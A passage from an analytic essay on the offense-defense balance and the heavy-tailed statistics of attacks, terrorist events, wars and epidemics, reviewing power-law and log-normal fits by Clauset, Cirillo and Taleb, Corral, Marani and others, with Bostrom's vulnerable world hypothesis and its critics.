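The defense stops 99.8 percent of all attacks and cuts average damage by 90 percent. It does not change how often attacks do more than 100 units of damage, because the profit-seekers never launched any that large.

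The example's weak point is its assumption that the defense stops none of the destruction-seeking attacks. Repairing a software flaw stops both thieves and saboteurs from using it. If the defense also stopped 90 percent of the destruction-seeking attacks, the chance of one above 1 million units would fall to 0.4 percent.

Varian's paper suggests one reason why the same defense might work so differently on the two groups. In his model, each side chooses how much effort to make, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The attacker gives up if its costs are higher than the defender's relative to what each stands to gain. Otherwise the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make the maximum effort. A thief and a saboteur may have the same costs, but the saboteur may value success a thousand times more, so a defense that makes theft pointless doesn't necessarily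 discourage sabotage. The model takes motives as given, so it doesn't show whether real attackers fall so clearly into two groups.

Theorem 5.12 in Nagaraj and Lee's paper formalizes the same idea. It measures the tail by expected shortfall, the average loss in some worst share of cases, such as the worst 5 percent. A destruction-seeking attacker hits the shared system with probability $p_a$ and causes a catastrophic loss of fixed size. In all other cases the loss is capped at a lower level. The average loss over the worst $p_a$ of cases, or any smaller share, then equals the catastrophic loss whatever the profit-seekers do. In their numerical example, $p_a$ is 4 percent and the catastrophic loss is 10. The average loss is 10 in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, but 8.27 in the worst 5 percent, because these include some ordinary attacks.

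The proof is short because the assumptions already imply most of the conclusion. The theorem assumes that there are only two types of attacker, that no loss falls between the worst ordinary loss and the catastrophe, and that the probability of the catastrophe is fixed. Expected shortfall can also stay the same when defense improves. If a better defense cut $p_a$ from 4 to 0.4 percent, the average loss over the worst 0.1 percent of cases would still be 10, even though catastrophes would be ten times rarer.

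Nagaraj and Lee infer that records of past incidents provide little evidence about the systemic risk, because they come mostly from attackers who had reasons to avoid the shared system. More records of the same kind would not correct this bias. The bias is a good reason not to extrapolate from ordinary thefts to catastrophes, but history is still somewhat informative, since failed attempts to cause a catastrophe can also leave evidence.

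Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that AI systems able to act on their own favor offense in the systemic tail, even if they favor defense in ordinary cases. This is close to the strongest form of the claim about AI risk, but it depends on assuming that an irreversible act takes no time and that monitoring has no effect on how often it happens. Under those assumptions, the only useful defense is to make the act impossible in advance. Real defenders can sometimes slow such acts down, as when a bank holds a large transfer until someone confirms it through a separate channel. Nagaraj and Lee count this as prevention, so they are less pessimistic about defense than their conclusion suggests.

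### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if the rare destructive attackers had a weapon that anyone could make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, people discover how to make nuclear weapons from simple, widely available materials. In reality, the weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has kept them in the hands of a few states. Nobody knew they would require these materials until physicists worked out the physics, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that later inventions will be as hard to misuse.

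Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. The danger comes from weak policing and global governance, combined with the wide range of human motives. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

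Making this group smaller does little to reduce the risk unless the group becomes very small. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to it, about 8,000 people in all, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of using a weapon that could devastate civilization on its own, such as an engineered pathogen. At least one of them will almost certainly use such a weapon within a year, even if the group shrinks by half. The chance falls to 1 percent only if the group shrinks to one person.

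The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has shown him data indicating that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that policies designed for very unlikely extremes will be bad ones. He acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim our world is vulnerable. The lack of a trend is evidence against a steadily growing danger, but weaker evidence against a single invention that abruptly changes the situation. However, almost any record so far is compatible with such an invention in the future, so the record can't give that hypothesis much support either.

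Other critics object to the remedies, which include surveillance of everyone. One such critique is the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. A reply to it points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. Even then, surveillance may not be necessary, because sufficiently good vaccines or protective equipment would limit the damage without anyone having to identify the attacker first.

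### Models in which large attacks are harder

The vulnerable world scenario requires a weapon that is both extremely destructive and easy to use. Larger attacks usually take more steps, and each step is another chance of getting caught. Suppose each step has a probability $d$ of exposing the plot, and every tenfold increase in damage takes $k$ more steps. The chance of finishing undetected then falls as a power of the damage, which adds $-k\log_{10}(1-d)$ to the tail exponent. If $k = 10$ and $d = 0.2$, an exponent of 1.1 becomes about 2.1, and an attack 1,000 times larger than the smallest becomes about 800 times rarer than it would be without the risk from the extra steps.

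If the number of steps grows in proportion to the damage, the tail shrinks exponentially and huge attacks practically disappear. But if large attacks take no more steps than small ones, detection makes attacks of every size rarer by the same factor, and the tail's exponent stays the same. Bombing a thousand buildings takes much more work than bombing one. Releasing a contagious pathogen that kills a thousand times as many people doesn't necessarily take more work, because the infection spreads by itself. The argument is therefore much more reassuring about bombs than about pathogens or computer worms.

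Each accomplice makes a plot more likely to be exposed. If each has a 2 percent chance of giving it away, a group of 5 has about a 10 percent chance of exposure and a group of 200 has a 98 percent chance. AI agents that could do the accomplices' work would remove some of the protection this risk gives defenders.

Lohn's paper includes a similar model of a computer network, in which the layers only have to delay an intruder until the defenders detect the intrusion. If detection takes as long on average as getting past one layer, the intruder has a 5 percent chance of passing three layers undetected and a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing ten. Speeding up both sides equally doesn't change these odds for a single attempt, though faster attackers can try more often.

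The need to defend themselves may also restrain attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because deterring an attack is cheap. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. The worst case is in between, where states need expensive arms to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the political scientist James Fearon's argument that offense dominance makes the outcome of a war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one.

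These results apply to states that have something to lose. They give little reassurance about attackers who are willing to die, or about weapons whose damage depends little on how heavily the user is armed.

### Missing numbers

Each of these models is consistent, and they disagree because they make different assumptions about attackers and defenses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that the same AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another.

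Lohn reports that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude. So in Nagaraj and Lee's model, a shared system could become the better target once it has a handful of users, or only once it has millions.

Defenders could in principle measure other numbers, but they may be running the wrong tests. Testing the three layers separately would show a 10 percent miss rate for each layer in every row of the table above. To find out whether 1 attack in 1,000 or 1 in 10 gets through, defenders would have to run the same attacks against all the layers together. A few hundred attacks would distinguish those two rates, but distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500 would take about 10,000. The test attacks would also have to resemble those a skilled attacker would choose.

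## Statistics of deaths in wars and terrorist attacks

Terrorism is one of the few kinds of attack with a record long enough to estimate a tail exponent. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) counted 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data. It could have been a freak event, or the smaller attacks could have given people reason to expect it.

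### The chance of an attack the size of September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tried to find out which it was. They used a later version of the same database, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and removed the New York attack before fitting any curve so it couldn't influence the answer. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

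Their method models only the tail. An automatic rule chose 10 deaths as the starting point that gives the best power-law fit, and 994 attacks killed at least that many people. The density exponent was 2.4 ± 0.1, so $a = 1.4$. To test the fit, they generated artificial records from the fitted curve. About 40 percent of these differed from the curve at least as much as the real record does, so the power law is a plausible description. The invented attacks in the earlier example of blocking and capping had the same minimum size and exponent, so their distribution is about as heavy-tailed as that of real terrorist attacks.

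The size of the result is easy to check. The probability that an attack killing at least ten people kills at least 3,000 is $300^{-1.4}$, or about 3.4 in 10,000. Among 994 such attacks, the expected number that large is 0.34, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.34}$, or 29 percent.

Clauset and Woodard also allowed for uncertainty about the exponent. They used a bootstrap, creating 10,000 new records by drawing attacks at random from the real one, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a curve to each record, calculated the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths, and averaged the results. They did the same for two other curves that the data couldn't rule out, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. The stretched exponential's tail thins out faster than a power law's but more slowly than an ordinary exponential's.

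| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

They put the chance at between 11 and 35 percent and concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. That range covers only the four best estimates, whose intervals together run from 6 to 67 percent.

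### Objections to the estimate

Several statisticians published comments alongside the paper. The most damaging is Mohler (2013), *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, which looked at attacks with explosives. When Clauset and Woodard analyzed each weapon separately, explosives were the most likely to cause another September 11, with a chance of 37 percent. But the fitted line does not fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings, which matter most for this estimate. When Mohler fitted a second, steeper line to the 43 bombings that killed more than 80 people, the chance fell to about 4 percent. He acknowledged that 40 to 50 events may be too few to estimate a tail.

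Mohler calculated that, if the power law were right, there was a 5 percent chance that the worst attack in the record would have killed more than about 12,000 people, and a 1 percent chance that it would have killed more than 37,000. He asked whether an attack with knives or firearms could kill that many. If it couldn't, the same curve can't describe all kinds of attack.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a comment with the same title, tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. In four of six tests, the 90 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. In the other two they contained it only 64 and 71 percent of the time, and in one of these the method tended to overestimate how heavy the tail was. Schoenberg (2013) suggested trying a curve that ends in a pure exponential, which fits some earthquake records better than a power law does. With that curve,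 September 11 might be an outlier after all.

Clauset and Woodard replied in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) that flexible curves can fit noise, and that only the power law had published explanations for why attacks would follow it. They conceded that modern statistics has no clear way to choose between tail models that start at different sizes.

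The estimate also depends on the choice of data. The Global Terrorism Database has almost three times as many deadly attacks for roughly the same years, partly because its definition of terrorism is broader. For example, it includes a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda that is not in the first database. The best fit to these data has a thinner tail, with $a = 1.91$, but the estimated chance of an attack the size of September 11 is higher, at 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent.

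All these calculations treat attacks as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. But real attacks come in clusters that last weeks or months, and campaigns start and end. White (2013) uses assassinations of American presidents to show the danger of assuming a constant rate. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901, so a forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

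### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack with at least 2,749 deaths in the decade from 2012 to 2021. Their estimate depended mostly on how many deadly attacks of any size there would be.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46% | 31% | 19% |
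| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No such attack happened. According to Statista, September 11 was still the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970 as of January 2024.

How much this counts against the forecast depends on which of the table's scenarios came true, and the decade was violent. *Recent Trends and Future Concerns in Worldwide Terrorism* (LaFree) reports that attacks rose from 1,333 in 2002 to 16,903 in 2014. Maryland Today (2020) reported nearly 8,500 for 2019. These totals come from the Global Terrorism Database and include attacks that killed nobody. Before 2008, about 39 percent of the attacks were deadly. At the same rate, there would have been about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019, somewhere between the "status quo" and "pessimistic" scenarios. The comparison is rough because the forecast used the narrower database.

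In the "status quo" scenario, the power law gave a 54 percent chance of a decade without such an attack and the log-normal gave 81 percent, so the outcome hardly favors either. In the "pessimistic" scenario the chances were 6 and 36 percent, which would favor the log-normal by about six to one. The quiet decade is therefore some evidence for a thinner tail, but one decade is too little data to decide between the two distributions.

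On October 7, 2023, less than two years after the forecast period ended, militants led by Hamas killed 1,200 people in Israel. Vision of Humanity (2024) calls this the largest single attack since September 11. Under the fitted power law, about 1 in 800 attacks with ten or more deaths is that large. The "status quo" scenario has about 165 such attacks a year, which implies one the size of October 7 about every five years. But the comparison depends on what counts as one attack. The database behind the curve has a separate entry for each target, city and day, and lists September 11 as three events, so it would have split October 7 into many.

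An attack's death toll also excludes the later deaths it leads to. Vision of Humanity put the number of Palestinians killed in Israel's military response to the Hamas attack of October 2023 at 25,000 by February 2024, about twenty times the number killed in the attack itself.

Terrorist attacks fell 22 percent to 3,350 in 2023, while deaths rose 22 percent to 8,352, according to Vision of Humanity's *Key findings from the 2024 Global Terrorism Index* (2024). The October 7 attack accounted for about 14 percent of those deaths, and without it deaths would have risen only 5 percent. No attack in 2024 was comparable. Vision of Humanity's *Global Terrorism Index 2025* (2025) reports that the deadliest organization, Islamic State with its affiliates, killed 1,805 people that year.

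### Weapons, countries and defenses

Clauset and colleagues estimated separate exponents for different weapons and groups of countries, counting the injured as well as the dead.

| Attacks | Number with casualties | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 1.17 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 |
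| Knives | 254 | 1.6 |
| In industrialized countries | 1,244 | 1.02 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 1.51 |

For the weapons that terrorists use most, the distributions of attack severity have fairly thin tails. Chemical and biological weapons have by far the heaviest tail, but that estimate comes from 19 attacks. The largest was the sarin gas attack in Tokyo, for which the data list about 5,000 casualties, a figure that Clauset and colleagues consider too high.

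The difference between countries is more relevant to the offense-defense balance. Industrialized countries had only 11 percent of the attacks, but on the fitted curves, an attack there had about a 1 in 660 chance of causing more than 1,000 casualties, compared with 1 in 2,200 elsewhere. This could be because police in rich countries mostly stop small attacks, because ambitious terrorists prefer rich countries as targets, or because crowded buildings and aircraft make large attacks possible. Clauset and colleagues think politics must be part of the explanation, because eight of the 30 industrialized countries had 84 percent of the attacks. Estimates like this also depend heavily on which attacks are fitted. Using deaths alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3 percent chance of an attack the size of September 11 in these countries when they fitted the whole distribution, and 22 percent when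 they fitted only attacks with ten or more deaths.

There is little sign that the exponent changed when governments tightened their defenses. Clauset and colleagues fitted a curve to each two-year period and found an exponent of about 1 until 1998 and about 1.5 afterwards. This apparent improvement coincides with a change in the database, which began to cover domestic attacks thoroughly in 1998. Domestic attacks are usually smaller than international ones. From 1998 to 2006, a period that includes the security measures introduced after September 11, the exponent showed no consistent trend. The growth in terrorism was mostly in small attacks. Large attacks came about every 6.9 days between 1977 and 1997 and every 5.3 days between 1998 and 2006, a small change compared with the variation from year to year.

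A stable exponent doesn't show that defenses failed. The exponent could also stay the same if defenders and attackers improved at the same pace, or if defenses stopped the same proportion of large attacks as small ones. The databases contain only attacks that took place, so the estimates already include the effects of past prevention, and nobody can separate them out.

### Violent events in 273 conflicts

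*Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) looks for the same pattern within wars. It fits a power law to each of 273 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016, using 105,685 events such as battles and bombings. The median exponent was $a = 1.5$, and 95 percent of the conflicts had exponents between 0.6 and 3.0. The exponents for attacks by 60 separate terrorist groups also clustered around 1.5.

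They then used a random third of the conflicts to predict, for each of the rest, how many events would reach a given size compared with how many would reach 1.5 times or twice that size. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical success rate was above 80 percent for comparing events of 10 or more deaths with those of 20 or more. Power laws gave more precise predictions than log-normals and were correct about as often.

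Spagat and colleagues conclude that no modern conflict is limited to small events. In 50 of their 273 conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people, and they advise the countries where such conflicts continue to prepare for much larger events. That seems sensible for events with a few hundred deaths. But the largest comparison they tested was between events of 50 and 100 deaths, and their predictions were already getting worse at those sizes. The power law did better than the log-normal in a comparison of events of 10 and 15 deaths, where the two curves differ little, so that result doesn't show which is right about events with thousands of deaths.

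The data may also lack some of the worst killings, because Spagat and colleagues had to drop death tolls that combined several events. Otherwise, a month of fighting would look like a single battle. When nobody survives or dares to keep a daily count, a combined total may be the only record.

### Two explanations for the pattern

Clauset and colleagues offer a simple model, similar to the earlier one in which larger attacks take more steps. Terrorists can do more damage the longer they plan, but they risk getting caught the whole time. Suppose the possible damage grows as $e^{gt}$ with planning time $t$, and the chance of not yet having been caught falls as $e^{-ht}$. An attack that does damage $x$ needs planning time $t = \ln(x)/g$, so

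$$P(\text{damage} \ge x) = e^{-h\ln(x)/g} = x^{-h/g}$$

The tail exponent is therefore $a = h/g$, the rate at which the police catch plotters divided by the rate at which planning makes an attack deadlier. The paper's formula has this ratio upside down, but the paper correctly concludes that the exponent is a little above 1 if the state has a slight advantage. Clauset and colleagues note that planning for September 11 reportedly began in 1996, while less organized groups later attacked the United Kingdom with less planning and did far less damage.

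This model provides one of the better arguments that ordinary defense also protects against the worst attacks. In the model, doubling the rate at which police catch plotters would raise the exponent from 1.4 to 2.8. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share at least as deadly as September 11 would then fall from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 7 million. But the model assumes that larger attacks always take longer to plan, and it is presented as a toy model.

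The other explanation is based on how fighters group together. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) describes fighters who form clusters (fusion), scatter when they sense danger (fission), and then form new clusters. If any two fighters can make contact, two clusters merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, because each member of one could link up with each member of the other. In the long run, the frequency of clusters of size $s$ becomes roughly proportional to $s^{-2.5}$. If all clusters attack equally often and kill in proportion to their size, death tolls follow the same curve, with $a = 1.5$. If fighters can only link up with others nearby, $a$ falls to 1.

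Huo and colleagues found an exponent of 1.6 for Gaza and the West Bank before October 7 and 1.0 after it. They argue that the exponent fell because the fighting moved into Gaza's streets and long-range communication became dangerous, so fighters could only join others nearby. A simpler explanation is that most of the deaths after October 7 came from Israel's military response, and a model of how militants group together may have little relevance to those deaths.

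In this model, the defender's job is to keep breaking clusters up. If breakups become very rare, one giant cluster containing a large share of all the fighters forms suddenly. It may draw on several organizations, so a defender who watches each one separately would miss it. Huo and colleagues date such a cluster to October 6, 2023, using membership data from militant groups' Telegram channels. But they fitted the model to those data afterwards, which is a much easier test than prediction.

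Extended versions of the theory can also fit a wide range of exponents, from 0.9 to 3.5, according to *David Versus Goliath* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2017). But the paper's data contained more than a few conflicts with exponents between 0.5 and 0.9, the heaviest tails, which the theory didn't explain.

### Whether wars have become deadlier

The distribution of deaths has a much heavier tail for wars than for terrorist attacks. Clauset and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.8 for wars between states and 1.38 for terrorist attacks. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in deaths makes wars about a sixth as frequent and terrorist attacks about a twenty-fourth as frequent.

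Maxwell Tabarrok used deaths in war to argue that new technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance. He cited a chart of the world's death rate from war between 1400 and 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Tabarrok concluded that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why AI would differ from every earlier technology.

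Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that death rates don't measure the balance, which concerns whether one particular side can take something from another. He suggested that changes in territory would be a better measure, and those do show a trend. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely controlled far less than 1 percent.

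O'Keefe also gives a different reading of the same chart, in which the typical year may not have changed but the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no war on the chart killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but since then several have in each century. No war matched the Thirty Years' War for about 300 years, until two comparable wars in the twentieth century.

The three largest wars are at best suggestive evidence of a trend. If wars of that size had occurred at random over the six centuries from 1400 to 2000, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the twentieth century would have been about 7 percent. The two world wars also weren't independent of each other, which makes it less surprising that both fell in the same century. Estimates of death tolls from the early centuries are also poor.

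A commenter on O'Keefe's essay offered a different explanation, that wars have come to involve more of the world at once without becoming more destructive. O'Keefe called this a good point. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, but it barely shows up in worldwide figures because the rest of the world wasn't involved. The world wars killed smaller shares of the populations of the countries that fought them, but much of the planet was fighting at the same time.

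The commenter's explanation supports Tabarrok on the effect of weapons, but it is little reassurance about the worst case. Suppose the world has 20 equally populous regions, each with a 5 percent chance per generation of a war that kills 5 percent of its people. The expected loss per generation is 0.25 percent of humanity whether or not the wars are connected. If the wars are independent, the chance that every region is at war in the same generation is practically zero, but if the regions always go to war together, there is a 5 percent chance per generation of losing 5 percent of humanity, with no untouched region to help the others recover.

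These records include no war in which nuclear powers used their arsenals against each other, and only 0.2 percent of the terrorist attacks that Clauset and colleagues analyzed involved chemical or biological weapons. Mohler doubted that attackers with knives or guns could kill as many people as the fitted curve allows. The curve could instead underestimate deaths from a contagious pathogen, because most of the data come from bombings and shootings, whose injuries do not spread from one victim to the next.

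## Statistics of epidemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for 82 percent of the deaths. Halving the toll of each of the other 68 would have reduced the total by only 9 percent.

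### The fitted tail

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more, and got a shape parameter of 1.62, so $a = 1/1.62 = 0.62$. The tail is heavier than those for wars (about 0.8) and terrorist attacks (about 1.4), and it implies an infinite mean. But the standard error is 0.52, and a shape parameter two standard errors lower would give $a = 1.7$ and a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make the mean finite. They add that the variance would still be infinite, so averages of past epidemics would remain unreliable.

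Many of the death tolls are rough guesses. Estimates for the plague of Justinian, for example, run from 25 to 100 million. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data, varying every toll at random by up to 20 percent, and the shape parameter stayed above 1 in all of them. That variation is much smaller than the fourfold range for the plague of Justinian, but they report the same conclusions when they use the lowest or the highest estimate for every epidemic.

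### The limit of world population

To keep deaths below the world population, Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail to transformed death tolls and then convert the result back. The transformation replaces each death toll $x$ with

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-x}{H-L}\right)$$

where $H$ is the world population, 7.7 billion, and $L$ is the smallest toll, 1,000. Tolls far below $H$ hardly change. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. Half the world population becomes 5.3 billion, 99 percent of it becomes 35 billion, and all of it becomes infinity. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, this method gives a mean of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the sample.

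Corral (2024) objects in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that nothing about epidemics justifies this formula. The fitted tail gives some probability to values of $z$ above the world population, and converting these back to deaths turns them into epidemics that kill at least 63 percent of humanity. In Corral's simplified version of the curve, about 1 in 700 epidemics above 200,000 deaths would be that bad, and they would contribute more than a quarter of the mean. Cutting the same power law off abruptly at the world population gives a mean of 18.3 million instead of 26.5 million. With the other limits Corral tried, the mean ranged from 2.7 to 29.9 million.

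Most of these curves are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 percent chance of including one that killed more people than that. Corral concludes that there is no point in calculating the mean, because it depends on the assumed limit.

### Power law or log-normal

Corral had already disputed the power law itself in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). A log-normal curve fits all 72 epidemics well. If the tail followed a power law, its exponent should stay about the same wherever the fit starts, but it drifts. Corral got 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest starting points. Data from a log-normal drift in the same way, because its tail gets steadily thinner. (Corral's exponents are lower than 0.62 mainly because he fitted a pure power law, while Cirillo and Taleb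 used a curve that only approaches one at large sizes.)

A formal test rejected the power law in favor of the log-normal except when Corral limited it to the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths. This is weak support for a power law among those 21, because the same test on artificial log-normal data also failed to reject a power law for the largest events, 23 on average. The drift above 1 is also only weak evidence against a power law, because few epidemics remain at the highest starting points, and with four epidemics the standard error is half the estimate.

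The simplest model of contagion gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. Each infected person infects $R$ others on average. Outbreaks stay small if $R$ is below 1, and either die out by chance or keep growing if it is above 1. When $R$ equals 1, the total number of deaths follows a power law with $a = 0.5$. Corral suggests that people may push real epidemics toward this point by taking more precautions as the epidemics grow, but he considers the model too simple to settle the matter.

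The dispute matters a great deal for the mean, which is infinite under a power law with an exponent below 1 and finite under a log-normal, but much less for the chance of a very large epidemic. The published parameters give these chances for an epidemic that has already killed 1,000 people.

| Curve | 10 million deaths or more | 100 million or more | 1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0 |
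| Cirillo and Taleb's tail (a = 0.62) | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Corral's power law above 33,000 deaths (a = 0.34) | 8.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Corral's power law above 360,000 deaths (a = 0.45) | 6.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Corral's log-normal | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The log-normal gives almost the same probability as Cirillo and Taleb's curve for an epidemic that kills 100 million people. Even at a billion deaths, the two differ less than Corral's two power laws do. Corral writes that log-normal risks can be "enormous". When Covid-19 had killed about a million people, he calculated its expected final toll as a mathematical exercise. Past epidemics that killed at least a million people had an average toll of roughly 20 million, while the log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million and the power law gave an infinite one.

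All the percentages in the table are probably too high, because the record leaves out many small epidemics. Only 2 of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths began before 1813, and the Black Death is the only entry between 737 and 1485. Corral easily found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that weren't on the list. Cirillo and Taleb tested for gaps by removing up to seven epidemics at random, but random removal can't correct a list in which large epidemics are overrepresented.

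The list also counts only 133,500 deaths from Covid-19, because it dates from April 2020. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (deaths beyond what earlier trends would predict) in 2020 and 2021, a figure cited in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. That figure would make Covid-19 the sixth deadliest epidemic on the list but would hardly change the statistics. The mean would rise from 4.9 to 5.1 million deaths, and Corral's exponent for the largest epidemics would fall by about 0.01.

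### The chance of a severe epidemic in a given year

The yearly risk from epidemics depends on how often they start as well as how severe they are. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known death tolls for 182 of them. It measured intensity, the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year of the epidemic. Intensity has no maximum, so it avoids the problem of the population limit. An epidemic that killed everyone in a month would have an intensity of 12,000. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7. The tail exponent for intensity was 0.71, so this larger record also has a very heavy tail.

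The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues kept the intensity curve fixed and let the frequency change. If one epidemic stays below intensity $i$ with probability $P(i)$, then all $n$ epidemics in a year stay below it with probability $P(i)^n$. They averaged $P(i)^n$ over the years in each 20-year period. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent. Such an epidemic would occur about once in 181 years at the rate of epidemics around 1918, and once in 879 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. For the intensity of Covid-19, which they put at 0.33 using reported deaths, the figure is once in 129 years.

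These risks are much lower than those Marani and colleagues first published, which were once in 400 years for the 1918 influenza and once in 59 years for Covid-19. The original paper also gave a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 might have been without restrictions. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) gives a 17 percent chance over a lifetime of 100 years.

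Madhav and colleagues estimate a much higher risk. They simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, using models of how diseases pass from animals to people and then spread, given today's population, travel, medicine and public health measures. They put the chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19 at 2 to 3 percent per year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one in 25 years would be 40 to 53 percent. Respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations, although some years had few deaths or none.

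The two estimates disagree even more than they appear to. Madhav and colleagues put the direct deaths from Covid-19 at 11 to 12 million in 2020 and 2021, about twice the reported number. With that toll, the curve from Marani and colleagues implies an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 only about once in 220 years. Neither estimate is clearly better, because the historical one assumes that epidemics are as severe as they were before 1945, and the simulations depend on many uncertain assumptions about present conditions.

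### Medicine and travel since the old epidemics

The historical record could overstate today's risk because medicine has improved. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Black Death killed about 35 percent of the world's population. No later epidemic on their list killed more than about 2.5 percent, the toll of the 1918 influenza. Covid-19 killed about 0.2 percent, even by the World Health Organization's estimate. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 to study diseases without the effects of vaccines and effective treatments.

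Three outbreaks of bubonic plague account for 62 percent of the deaths on Cirillo and Taleb's list. Madhav and colleagues exclude bacterial diseases such as plague from their simulations because treatments exist. The tail is still heavy without plague, since a power law fitted to the 16 other epidemics above 360,000 deaths has an exponent of about 0.5, plus or minus 0.1. The 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19 were all viral, and each spread widely before anyone had an effective vaccine or treatment.

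The historical record may understate the current risk of epidemics because people now travel more and live closer together. In 2003, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Six of them took international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. Madhav and colleagues also cite evidence that diseases are passing from animals to people more often. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 292 years instead of every 879.

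There is some evidence that the tail is getting heavier. When Madhav and colleagues fitted a curve to outbreaks since 1970 of diseases from animals, the estimated size of the worst 1 percent grew as they added more recent years. They note that this could be because outbreaks are getting worse or because a longer record is more likely to include a rare large event. They think both are probably true, and that the risk over the next few decades is more likely to rise than stay constant.

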